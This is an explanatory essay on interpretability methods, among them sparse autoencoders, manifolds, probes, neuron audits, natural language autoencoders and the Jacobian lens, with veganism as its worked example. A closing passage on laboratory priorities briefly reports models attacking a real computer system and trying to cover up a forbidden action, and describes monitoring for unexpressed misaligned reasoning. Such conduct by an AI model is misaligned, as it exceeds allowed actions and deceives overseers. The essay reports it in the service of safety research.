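Some researchers think single directions are the wrong thing to look for. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied the days of the week and concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for each concept lay along a smooth curve or surface, which they call a manifold. Moving the activations from the centre for "Wednesday" to the centre for "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape appears to affect the model's output.

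They then trained autoencoders on artificial mixtures of known manifolds. At one level of sparsity, a small fixed group of features described each manifold as a whole. Unrelated manifolds shared features when too few were active, and each manifold had redundant features when too many were. In real language models, they found a fragmented mixture of features, some of which respond to a narrow range of values while others overlap.

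This account explains several earlier problems. Many different sets of short overlapping pieces can cover the same curve, so different runs could produce different sets. Turning up one piece by itself could also push the activations off the curve, which would make steering unreliable. To find the whole curve, Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

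It isn't clear whether veganism is such a concept, but it could be if the model places people on a scale from eating less meat, through vegetarianism, to refusing every animal product. A researcher could write sentences at ten points along that scale and record how active each candidate feature is on them. A feature that peaked at vegetarianism and weakened on either side would look like a piece of a curve. A veganism feature might be only weakly active on Maria, who refuses meat but eats cheese, and this would then reflect her place on the scale rather than a fault in the feature.

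In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when features can separate it from everything else. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. They prove that one feature is enough only if a flat boundary can separate all the concept's examples from everything else. Several features that must all be active can mark out a more enclosed region, but that region can't have dents or holes.

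Suppose dietary strictness is scored from 0 to 10, with meat eaters at 0–3, vegetarians at 4–6 and vegans at 7–10. One feature that is active above 6.5 separates the vegans from everyone else. Separating the vegetarians takes two features, one active above 3.5 and one active below 6.5, because meat eaters score lower and vegans score higher. If texts about the vegan ethic formed two clusters with texts about medical diets between them, even requiring several features to be active at once would not separate the vegan texts from the medical ones. The dictionary would need a different feature for each cluster, which a researcher would see as feature splitting.

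Zhang and colleagues illustrate their theory with artificial clusters, photographs from ten classes and Yelp reviews labelled by star rating. Their proofs show which concepts features could separate, but not which features training will produce. As with the classifier search, success on a few dozen vegan sentences would be weak evidence about the concept's shape, because real activations have thousands of dimensions.

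### The argument for real units

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest recent case that features are real. They assume that a model builds every representation from a fixed set, or dictionary, of "atomic" features, with only a few active at a time. They prove that if those features occur in enough combinations, no other dictionary can describe the same representations exactly with fewer active features. A smaller dictionary could do so only with at least twice as many active features on some inputs.

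In the example of two runs whose features span the same space, sparse training should favor the original set if the texts vary along three separate directions, because a rotated set has to use several features where the original uses one. If runs keep finding different sets, that suggests that training is falling short of the best dictionary, or that no set is much sparser than the others.

The theory predicts that small dictionaries find the most common atomic features and that larger ones keep them while adding rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector:

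- About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15%.
- For spelling, geography and biological species, the largest two sizes gave the best detection of both general and narrow concepts.

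They also found cases where a general feature disappeared and then came back as the dictionary grew. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature caught at least 88% of the words in each of four groups starting with "a". At 2,048 features, the best general feature caught all the words starting with "ah" but only 24% to 39% of the words in each of the other three groups. At 131,072 features, there was again a general feature, which caught at least 93% of each group.

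Their explanation depends on how many features a dictionary has available for the concept. Suppose veganism has a general part and two narrower parts, diet and ethics. With one feature, the dictionary learns a blend that is active on all vegan text. With two, it learns "veganism plus diet" and "veganism plus ethics", and loses the general feature. With three, it can learn the general feature and both narrower ones. On this account, the general feature lost to splitting can return in a large enough dictionary.

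That is hard to reconcile with San Francisco's eleven features in a dictionary 256 times the size of the largest one in these tests. Peng and colleagues argue that Sonnet's sparsity penalty was too strong. They have some evidence, since the disappearance in their own tests no longer occurred when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features. But if the penalty can explain any splitting in a large dictionary, the theory becomes difficult to refute. Anthropic could test their explanation by retraining the dictionary with a weaker penalty and checking whether a general San Francisco feature returns.

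The theory can also account for the findings on manifolds. Peng and colleagues show that features with correlated activity can produce curved shapes even if their directions are unrelated, and that small sets of features can reproduce the curves for dates and colours. So a curve in the activations doesn't prove that the model lacks atomic features.

These impressive results come from embedding models, and the authors suggest testing residual streams next. Their matching rule is also looser than Paulo and Belrose's, since it doesn't require the encoder directions to agree. The 70% figure is for small dictionaries, whose features tend to be common, and more common features were more likely to persist. A feature for the word "vegan" is therefore more likely to recur than a feature for the ethic, which is much rarer.

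### What would favour each view

Paulo and Belrose draw the opposite conclusion from their own results. They think a dictionary is best seen as a practical way to divide up the activations, and that its categories can always be divided further. To support this view, Chanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second autoencoder, trained on a dictionary's directions, split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A veganism feature might similarly split into parts for food, animals and moral refusal.

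These predictions for veganism are invented, but a researcher could test all of them on an open model.

| Test | If veganism is a single real unit | If the feature is one useful description among several |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from new random starts | nearly every run has a feature that passes the same contrast tests | one run has a general feature, another has diet and ethics, a third has honey and wool |
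| Enlarge the dictionary and allow more active features | a general feature remains beside the narrower ones | the general feature gives way to a different set each time |
| Ablate the best feature | answers about shoes, honey and cosmetics all change | only ablating a group changes them all, and groups from different runs have similar effects |
| Use sentences of increasing strictness | one feature separates vegans from everyone else in every run | several features peak at different points, which vary between runs |

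No single row would be decisive. A common phrase could produce the same feature in every run, which is why the contrast tests matter. A real unit could fail the ablation test if other features compensated for its loss. The answer may also differ between concepts, since a bridge with one name is a better candidate for a single unit than a moral idea like veganism, which people express in many ways, such as refusing a scarf or honey.

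The choice matters less for some uses than for others. A company that wanted to flag conversations about veganism could use whichever features worked in its own dictionary, even if another training run would have produced different ones. But a claim that a model separates the vegan ethic from the vegan diet needs support from several dictionaries. If neither single features nor groups of features recur across them, the separation may exist only in the dictionary where it was found.

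## What other methods find for the same concept

A feature that reappears in several dictionaries could still be an artifact of the method, because autoencoders trained in the same way share the same biases. If they tend to miss rare concepts, for example, training five of them won't make the vegan ethic easier to find. Other methods of interpreting a model have different biases, so if one of them finds the same direction or picks out the same texts, the feature is less likely to be an artifact of how the autoencoders were trained.

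Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if both could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each method has a one in five chance of picking up the word "vegan" instead of the ethic. If their mistakes are independent, both will pick up the word only one time in 25. But if a researcher gives both methods the same examples, and every example of the ethic contains the word, they will probably make the same mistake.

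### Comparing a feature with another direction

Many of these methods produce a direction in activation space, so the quickest comparison is cosine similarity. Random directions in a large residual stream hardly overlap, so a similarity of 0.3 would almost certainly not be chance. But the overlap could come from food or the word, so the similarity with the principle feature should also be clearly higher than with the features for those two.

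It makes sense to compare a direction fitted for detection with the feature's encoder direction, and one meant for steering with its decoder direction.

Another comparison uses the same texts. The invented candidate in the contrast test was active on 110 of 300 sentences. Suppose another method picks out 120 of them and the two overlap on 90. Unrelated methods would overlap on about 44, so this is real agreement, but it covers only 64% of the 140 sentences that either picked out. Ordinary web text would make the agreement look much better than it is. If each method is active on one sentence in 1,000, they agree at least 99.8% of the time because both are nearly always inactive.

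The disagreements can be more informative than the total. If the other method detects most of the 19 sentences about the ethic that the candidate missed, the information is in the activations and the feature is incomplete. If both are active on the sentences about bigger cages for hens, they may agree because both track animal welfare.

The directions can also be compared by steering. The researcher adds the same length of each direction on the same prompts about shoes, honey and routers, and records how the odds of particular answers change. If both directions raise the odds of canvas over leather and don't affect the router answers, the later layers seem to process them similarly, even if their cosine similarity is modest.

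### Probes fitted to labelled examples

A probe needs no dictionary, only examples that people have labelled. The simplest version, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates with an imaginary model of three neurons, relies on averages. The difference-of-means probe subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it:

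$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{n_+} \sum_{j \in \text{with}} \mathbf{x}_j - \frac{1}{n_-} \sum_{k \in \text{without}} \mathbf{x}_k$$

Here *n* with a plus or minus is the number of examples of each kind. The dot product of **w** with a new activation gives a score for the concept, and adding a multiple of **w** to the residual stream steers the model.

The choice of examples determines what the probe finds. In the worked example with a residual stream of three numbers, suppose the vegan texts have average strengths of 1 for food, 2 for principle and 2 for the word, while the other texts have 1 for food and nothing else. The food cancels out, which leaves:

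$$\mathbf{w} = 2(0, 0.6, 0.8) + 2(0, 0.8, -0.6) = (0, 2.8, 0.4)$$

This probe has a similarity of 0.71 with both the principle feature and the word feature. If the researcher rewrites the examples to include sentences about the Vegan amplifier, so that the word is equally common in both groups, the word cancels out too. The probe becomes (0, 1.2, 1.6), which is exactly the direction of the principle feature.

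Templeton and colleagues tried probes on Claude 3 Sonnet with only a few examples per concept. The resulting directions were hard to interpret, and most of them failed to steer the model. Random variation between the examples may explain part of this. If everything else in the activations varies independently of the concept, the similarity between the probe and the concept's true direction is roughly:

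$$\text{similarity} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2R/n}}$$

*R* is the variance from everything else divided by the squared length of the concept's contribution, and *n* is the number of examples of each kind. If the concept accounts for 5% of the total, *R* is 19:

| Examples of each kind | Approximate similarity to the true direction |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 |

A probe fitted to three sentences about wool, honey and silk would mostly reflect whatever else those sentences were about. More examples reduce this problem, but they don't remove a consistent difference between the groups, such as the word "vegan" appearing in only one of them.

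Later comparisons favour probes when the concept is known in advance. Peng and colleagues, in their position paper on sparse autoencoders, describe an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Kantamneni's team fitted one classifier to the activations of Gemma 2 9B and another to the features of a sparse autoencoder. They also compared the two with little data, wrong labels and unbalanced groups, and the classifier that used features didn't outperform the other in any of these settings. In the AxBench tests of 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was present, also beat the autoencoder at detection.

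Peng and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder is at a disadvantage because its reconstruction loses information. If the lost information includes part of the vegan ethic, a probe on the original activations can still use it, unlike a feature.

These results contradict each other less than they seem to. Templeton and colleagues compared probes built from a handful of examples with features already learned from a huge amount of text. Kantamneni's team gave both methods the same labels and measured which classified better. For someone with a thousand labelled sentences about veganism, a probe is probably the better detector.

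In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. The team therefore decided to give research on autoencoders lower priority, a decision noted by Peng and colleagues. Supervised methods have also become easy to apply to long lists of concepts. Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, extracted vectors for 512 concepts and used vectors of this kind to steer and monitor models.

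None of this shows that a probe is better evidence of how the model represents veganism. A probe is trained to find a difference that someone has labeled. An autoencoder is trained without those labels, so a feature for the ethic would suggest that the ethic is a common enough pattern in the activations to warrant its own feature. Agreement between the two methods is informative because the probe's labels can't have influenced the autoencoder's dictionary.

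### Whether neurons are readable after all

Dictionaries are only necessary if the model's own neurons are too hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues supported the need for dictionaries by finding that 82% of the features they sampled had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. At a correlation of 0.3, one quantity accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other, so for most features even the best single neuron was a poor substitute.

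Earlier work on neurons had also been discouraging. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described weren't very interesting.

In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an American AI company. He thinks neurons mostly group related things together, and that poor tools and faults in early models made the groups look arbitrary. His evidence includes:

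- a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained (a pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range)
- a retrained version of InceptionV1, an early image model, in which 99–100% of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, compared with almost none before
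- versions of that model across a 300-fold range of sizes, all of them broadly readable, with smaller versions using coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car

He also revisited GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, compared with 1.7% in 2023. The sample size gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, far smaller than the uncertainty over what counts as one meaning. The following month, researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme also argued that neurons are more readable than the field had assumed.

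Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy" during training, then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization. A neuron could similarly begin with the word "vegan", spread to "plant-based" and end up active on "sheep aren't ours to use". The same neuron would then respond to the word, the food and the ethic, and there might be no single answer to which of them it tracks.

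Critics mainly object to the standard for deciding that a neuron has a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines it too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples still look like mixtures of meanings. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something quite different in combination with others.

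In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and different ways of judging a neuron. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentages a rough guide that depends on how far one looks into weak activations. His weaker examples include a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds to other voyages and to steam engines.

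thezvi also quotes the case of a neuron in a frontier model that was active on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained words with "pr". This is an impressive explanation of a mixture that seemed random, but the common element is only a pair of letters, so a neuron can have a single job and still detect just a surface feature of the text.

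Both sides' main figures could be correct, because Templeton and colleagues started from features and looked for matching neurons, while Cammarata looked for explanations of individual neurons. Every neuron could have a clear meaning even if none matched the vegan ethic, which might instead depend on neurons for animals, refusal and moral blame. The largest Sonnet dictionary also had about 12 million live features, so a model with fewer neurons than that could not have a separate neuron for each.

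An older way to check for a named concept is to fit a sparse probe, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues did. The probe may use only *k* neurons, so with *k* = 1 it finds the single neuron that best predicts the concept. If one neuron separated the vegan ethic from diets and brand names almost as well as a probe that used all of them, that would be strong evidence for a veganism neuron. If accuracy kept rising until *k* reached 50, the model would probably be spreading the concept across many neurons, even if each one was easy to interpret.

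### Descriptions written from an activation

The remaining methods turn activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

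$$\text{loss} = \text{mean}\left( |\mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z)|^2 \right)$$

Here **h** is the original activation, *z* is the description and AR is the reconstructor. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't grade the description directly. Instead, they can check whether it contains enough information to recover the activation.

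The training doesn't require the description to make sense to people, so the pair could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of text, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. Training on the summaries alone gave reconstructions that explained about 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60–80%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to three production models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

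To test for veganism, a researcher could collect descriptions at the end of each sentence in the contrast set, shuffle them, and have someone count those that mention avoiding animal products on principle. "He gave away his wool coats, because sheep aren't ours to use" should produce such descriptions, and the sentence about the rash should not. Unlike a search through a dictionary, this test doesn't require the concept to have its own feature.

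But the verbalizer is a capable language model, so if the activation contains only "wool", "sheep" and "refusal", it could infer that the writer is probably vegan. The word "vegan" would then appear in the description even though the original model had never made that inference. The verbalizer also produces false details, and might name a king who does not appear in a text about a historical dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. For veganism, a correct theme is not enough, because a researcher needs to rule out the themes "special diets" and "kindness to animals".

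Editing the description gives a stronger test. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

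Adding this direction to the model's activation at the line break made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings when the steering was strong enough. It worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

The same edit could change "refuses wool because using animals is wrong" to "refuses wool because it itches". If adding the difference, **Δ**, made the model recommend leather shoes, the model would very probably be using what was described as the ethic. **Δ** can also be compared with the decoder vector of a veganism feature, and should point in roughly the opposite direction because the edit removes the ethic.

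Outsiders can't run the method on Claude, but Neuronpedia offers versions of it for several open models.

### The Jacobian lens and longer concepts

The promoted tokens on Neuronpedia leave out whatever the later layers do. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, adds the average effect of those layers. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the formula:

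$$J_\ell = \text{mean}\left( \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final}, t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell, t}} \right), \qquad \text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left( W_U \, N(J_\ell \mathbf{h}_\ell) \right)$$

The matrix *J* records how a small change at layer *ℓ* and token *t* affects the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over many texts. *N* is the model's usual rescaling step. The output weights *W* then turn the result into a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are those the model is, on average, ready to output.

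This suits veganism because "vegan" is often a single token. A researcher could check whether "vegan" reaches the top of the list on the sentence about wool coats, which never uses the word. The lentil recipe is an essential control because "vegan" might rank just as high there. The lens also assigns each token a direction at each layer, so a researcher can measure the similarity between the direction for "vegan" and a candidate feature's encoder. High similarity would be ambiguous, however, because a direction for being about to say "vegan" could equally belong to a feature for the word rather than the concept.

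A researcher can check the readout with questions that have a known but unstated intermediate step. An invented example is "The British society for people who refuse honey, wool and leather on principle was founded in the year". "Vegan" should appear in the readout before the model gives the answer, 1944. If the researcher then replaced the direction for "vegan" with the one for "vegetarian", the answer should change to 1847, when the Vegetarian Society was founded. This would show that the model had connected the ethic with its name, but not that it applied the ethic to anything.

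Many concepts take more than one token to name. Gong and colleagues use the example of "black hole", where the J-lens may show only "black", which would also fit "black coffee". Their Concept Lens uses the highest-ranked tokens and the original text to suggest longer phrases. It then puts each phrase into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember the concept, followed by a neutral sentence about Paris. The activations during the neutral sentence, minus their usual values, give a direction for the whole phrase. Finally, Concept Lens scores how well each direction matches the activation under study.

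The researchers tested five open models on 2,400 questions in which an unstated concept, several tokens long, led to the answer. On average, the J-lens ranked the right concept in the top ten for 36.6% of the questions, a related method called the R-lens for 54.5%, and an earlier method that relies on a fixed list of concepts for 21.7%. Most failures happened because the right phrase was not among the suggestions. When the researchers added it by hand, it reached the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of the questions, depending on the model and the lens.

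A search for veganism could use this, because the researcher already has the phrases. "Avoiding animal products on principle", "plant-based diet", "concern for animal welfare" and the single token "vegan" could all be ranked on the same sentence. If the first phrase ranked highest for the wool coats and low for the lentils, the readout would give clearer evidence of the ethic than a single token can. Long phrases like these may work less well than the paper's examples, which are mostly short names and terms.

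Gong and colleagues also swapped one concept's direction for another's, and answers shifted towards those associated with the replacement. The swap tests whether the direction affects the answer. This matters because the model sees the original text when it suggests phrases, so it could propose "veganism" just from reading about wool. The score also guards against this, since it doesn't depend on how likely the suggestion was.

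### Where laboratories now put their effort

The two companies whose work features most in this field have moved away from trying to explain entire models. On 1 December 2025, Smith, Neel Nanda and other colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) that their team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". The team now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress by experiment. In practice, this tends to mean using lightweight tools such as probes and steering (*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, 2025).

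Anthropic described a similar change a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed mainly to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. The team now puts more weight on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned thinking they don't express and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

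Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Investigators also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a real computer system or tried to cover up a forbidden action. These questions are about particular events, and researchers can often investigate them with a probe or a written description without first cataloguing everything the model represents.

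A laboratory that wants to know whether its model has recognised a customer as vegan now has quicker ways to find out than another dictionary study on the scale of the Sonnet work. This makes such a study less likely for a concept like veganism, which isn't a safety problem.

There is still interest in explaining whole models. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. If neurons prove as readable as Cammarata believes, a company could look for veganism directly in the model's neurons, without training a dictionary first.
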